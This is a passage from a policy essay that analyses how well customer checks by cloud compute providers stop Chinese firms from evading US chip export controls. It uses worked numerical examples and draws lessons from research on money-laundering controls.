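Of the 100 companies, 60 try to evade the checks and 54 of those get in, so evasion succeeds in 90 percent of attempts. The checks still stop or expose 61 of the 100 companies, and some of the other 39 probably start late or pay more.

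The success rate can even rise as deterrence improves. If five of the six refused companies had realised that they would fail and not applied, 54 of 55 attempts (98 percent) would have succeeded, although the same number of companies would have got chips.

The figure of 61 may be too high, because some of the 40 might have given up anyway. If 30 of them would have found Chinese chips good enough, the checks made a difference in only 31 cases. Identifying the other 15 also does little good unless somebody then closes their accounts or punishes them.

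Whether 61 or 31 is enough depends on what the checks cost. If providers checked 10,000 large customers at $4,500 each, the highest figure in the bank survey that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited, the total would be $45 million. That is about $740,000 for each company stopped or exposed if the number is 61, and $1.5 million if it is 31. By comparison, renting 800 H100s costs $35 million a year.

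### The missing denominator

Nobody knows how often attempts to evade the checks succeed. The public mostly hears of evasion that succeeded and later came to light. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions that Nvidia B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. The discovery suggests that somebody got around the chip controls, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. If 54 companies got past the checks, the success rate would be 90 percent with six others kept out and about 10 percent with 500 kept out. No provider appears to publish how many customers it refuses.

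Ferwerda (2026), in *The money laundering market*, notes that both parties to a laundering deal take part willingly, so no victim reports it and it is discovered only when someone investigates. Renting compute through a front company is similar, since the user and the helper both gain and the provider may not know.

Known cases also overrepresent failed controls. *Making sense of professional enablers' involvement in laundering organized crime proceeds* points out that whistleblowers and criminal trials reveal only cases where controls failed or insiders bypassed them. In the 1MDB scandal, in which insiders stole billions from Malaysia, compliance officers at Goldman Sachs objected to taking the businessman Jho Low as a private client, but senior executives found ways to hide his involvement. If the objections had worked, the only trace of them would probably have been an internal memo.

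The evaders who are detected may be unrepresentative too. Ferwerda observes that old money-laundering methods keep appearing in criminal cases, either because criminals do not need new ones or because investigators recognise the old ones more easily.

The number of successful evaders is disputed because a 2025 rental may count as evasion under BIS's new reading of its 2023 control but as ordinary business under the reading common in the industry at the time.

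The premise that most attempts to evade compute providers' checks succeed is a guess, because the total number of attempts is unknown. This does not show that evasion is rare. Findley, Nielson and Sharman could calculate a failure rate for firms that set up companies because they sent the requests themselves, and the rate was high.

### When the dangerous customers get in

The 100 companies may also differ in how much harm they would do. Let the total danger be 100 units, and compare an even spread with one in which the 54 companies that get in account for nearly all of it:

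| What happens | Companies | Danger, evenly spread | Danger, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Fail to find a provider | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Get in, later identified | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Get in, never identified | 39 | 39 | 90 |
| **Stopped or exposed** | **61** | **61** | **10** |

If the danger is concentrated, the checks still stop or expose 61 companies, but those companies account for only a tenth of the danger. In that case the checks are probably not worth having. Evasion is no more common than before, so its frequency cannot be the reason.

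Something like the concentrated case is plausible, because higher costs mainly put off companies that barely find access worth the price, not a military laboratory that will pay almost anything. However, a company can also value chips highly for harmless reasons, such as recommending videos, and the largest orders have the fewest possible sellers. Even a moderate difference would matter, because the checks miss over half of the danger if the 39 unidentified companies are on average more than 1.6 times as dangerous as the other 61.

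In that case, the main remaining benefit is delay. Sytsma recommends using that time to control the inputs that turn an AI capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models have spread.

### What each goal needs when evasion is common

Blocking fails each time a company evades the checks, but it can still work against a particular group, such as customers who need 100,000 chips in one place, even if smaller customers routinely evade them.

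**Delay can still deter evasion if its costs recur for each customer.** When many companies evade, intermediaries specialise, and several customers can share the expense of setting up a front. In the running example, the Shenzhen company gains 31.9 from evading after a six-month delay and faces an extra cost of 10 and an expected penalty of 30. Suppose 6 of the 10 are set-up costs, which ten customers share. Each then pays 4.6, and adding the expected penalty brings the total to 34.6, which still deters the company. If the whole 10 were a set-up cost, each would pay 1, the total would fall to 31, and the company would evade. An experienced intermediary may also shorten the delay. Even with recurring costs, evasion would be profitable if the delay fell from six months to less than five.

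Common evasion weakens deterrence because investigators can handle only so many cases, but checks still deter evasion if the deal needs someone within reach of the law who has more to lose than to gain. If investigators identify 15 evaders a year however many there are, each of 54 evaders faces a 28 percent chance of identification. That is below the 33 percent needed to deter the Shenzhen company through legal risk alone, but about four times the 7 percent needed to deter its helper in Singapore. If the helper's fee stays the same, the number of evaders would have to exceed 225 before the risk became too low to deter the helper.

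Investigators can also catch evaders through the outside help they need. According to Ferwerda, the Medellín drug cartel had trouble finding launderers in the 1980s and ended up using services offered by undercover US agents. Enforcement can reach chip sellers too, and some reportedly began refusing to supply data centres with Chinese tenants within days of the remote-access rule. Deterrence fails if the Shenzhen company can do without outside helpers and chip sellers, for instance by running the front with its own staff and renting from a provider that needs no more American chips.

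Customer checks can still support attribution when evasion is common, if the records are accurate enough and investigators get them in time. Suppose the records of 27 of the 54 accounts would lead to the real owner, but investigators request only 15 of these sets before the provider deletes them. Keeping records longer could raise the number of identified companies from 15 to 27 without keeping anyone out. A stricter identity check would not raise it if forged papers still passed. Bank records have remained useful despite widespread money laundering, since American tax investigators search bank reports in nearly all their criminal cases.

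### Moving from one goal to another

The strongest counter-argument is that having four goals lets supporters defend any failing policy, because no result would count as failure. BIS announced the remote-access rule as a way to stop circumvention. But if Chinese companies are still renting large numbers of chips through front companies in 2028, supporters can say that the aim was to make those chips more expensive. If the price is normal, they can point to the companies that never tried to evade the rule, which nobody can count. If plenty of companies are trying, they can say that the records will eventually identify them.

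Checks that have no effect could also look successful by luck. Suppose each of the four goals has a rough measure that looks good by chance one time in five. If the measures are independent, at least one will look good 59 percent of the time.

Money-laundering policy shows that the worry is realistic. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, writes that it has never been clear what the system was trying to achieve beyond "more of what we have been doing". He suspects that this vagueness helps to explain the system's lasting appeal. Ferwerda (2018) reports that European policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors named many different goals, including reducing crime, confiscating criminals' assets, fighting tax evasion and complying with the international recommendations on money laundering. A country can comply with those recommendations by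 passing laws and filling in forms, even if crime does not fall.

The government must choose its goals and measures before it sees the results, so that it can't change them to fit. Judging Executive Order 13984 by attribution meets this standard, because the order named helping investigations as an aim when it was issued in 2021. By the same standard, routine evasion would mean that the remote-access rule had failed at the aim BIS stated for it.

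### The dispute over money-laundering controls

Ronald Pol wrote the best-known attack on the bank checks that inspired the proposals for compute. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), he estimates that the controls affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what they recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of some $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties. Pol adds that the system has had no specific, measurable objectives for reducing crime since 1990, and that the newer "outcome" ratings do not supply them. Judge and Kashyap also write that the current system "seems far from effective", though they propose principles for improving it rather than abolishing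 it.

Pol's figures are rough, and he writes that he is "applying a broad brush". Ferwerda warns in a 2026 paper that estimates of compliance costs generally come from the industry itself, and that the often-quoted estimate that laundering amounts to 2 to 5 percent of world output had no empirical basis. But better figures would be unlikely to show that the controls are an effective way to seize money, because criminal funds would have to be a tenth of what Pol assumes for the recovered share to reach even 1 percent.

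A stronger reply is that recovered money measures only one of the system's aims. It leaves out crimes the controls deterred and convictions that bank records made possible. Pol himself says the main goal was to reduce serious crime and that nobody set measures for it. A low recovery rate therefore cannot show whether the controls reduced crime.

*Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, a report by Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter, found no convincing evidence that anti-money-laundering controls reduced crime or its proceeds, according to a summary of the report. Levi nevertheless thought it "entirely possible" that better laws and tools had reduced certain crimes, although they had not stopped some huge laundering schemes at big banks.

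The controls can also be judged by what launderers charge. Ferwerda expects demand for laundering to respond little to price, because large criminal earnings are almost worthless to criminals who can't spend them. Good controls might therefore raise the price and make crime less profitable without reducing the amount laundered. He cites a study by Nazzari and Favarin of 90 American criminal cases from 2007 to 2024, in which the median fee was 9 percent. A guest commentary for RUSI describes typical fees of around 8 to 9 percent as a cost of doing business, not a deterrent.

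That reading may understate the cost, since many fees cover only one step, such as carrying cash across a border. The median fee for drug money was 7 percent, and a criminal who paid that at each of four steps would lose about 25 percent of the money. A criminal who disguises the money as the profits of an American company also pays 21 percent federal tax on it. But part of the fee may be unrelated to the controls. Customers cannot safely compare launderers, so a launderer can charge more than the risk justifies. Separating these explanations would require data on fees from before and after the controls tightened. Ferwerda concludes that it is still unclear whether tighter controls raised the price, reduced the supply of launderers or made anyone safer.

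Regulators fined financial institutions $36 billion between 2008 and 2019, according to Levi. They enforced the rules heavily without knowing how much crime the rules prevented.

### Measures to choose in advance

Compute providers could avoid repeating this if the government and researchers start measuring now. Each goal needs its own measure:

| Goal | Measure | Who holds the data | Main weakness |
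|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Share of test fronts that get access when each may apply to ten providers | Whoever runs the test | Real evaders may be more skilful |
| Delay | Extra price per chip-hour and extra waiting time for fronts, compared with ordinary customers of the same provider | Providers and intermediaries | Covers only fronts that investigators have found |
| Deterrence | Share of intermediaries who agree to a test request to front for a restricted company, before and after a well-publicised penalty | Investigators | Intermediaries may suspect a test |
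| Attribution | Share of test accounts whose owner investigators name correctly, and how long they take | Providers hold the records, investigators the results | Investigators may try harder if they know about the test |

The tests would need official permission, since otherwise the testers might break the law. They solve the denominator problem because the tester knows how many fronts applied. The government should say beforehand what result would count as failure, such as more than a fifth of the test fronts getting in.

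Random audits could estimate how many fronts have got past the checks. Suppose 2,000 customers rent enough chips to matter, and auditors choose 200 of them at random and investigate each as thoroughly as they can. If they find six fronts, the best estimate for all 2,000 is 60, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 22 to 128. This would still leave out any front that a thorough audit cannot detect, and anyone who gave up or failed to get in.

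Measuring delay requires prices from before the rule takes full effect, and these will be hard to reconstruct later. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Commenters could ask BIS to publish its measures and to collect baseline prices before the February licence deadline.

Several parties already hold most of the raw data. Providers have their billing records. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that they probably also collect some information on their largest customers, but considers this informal awareness no substitute for structured checks and reports to the government. Chip sellers must now keep records of data centres' customer checks, according to National Law Review, so BIS could get some of the data from a small number of American sellers without approaching every foreign provider. BIS itself should choose which accounts to audit, because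 a provider that finds many fronts among its own customers has little reason to report them all.
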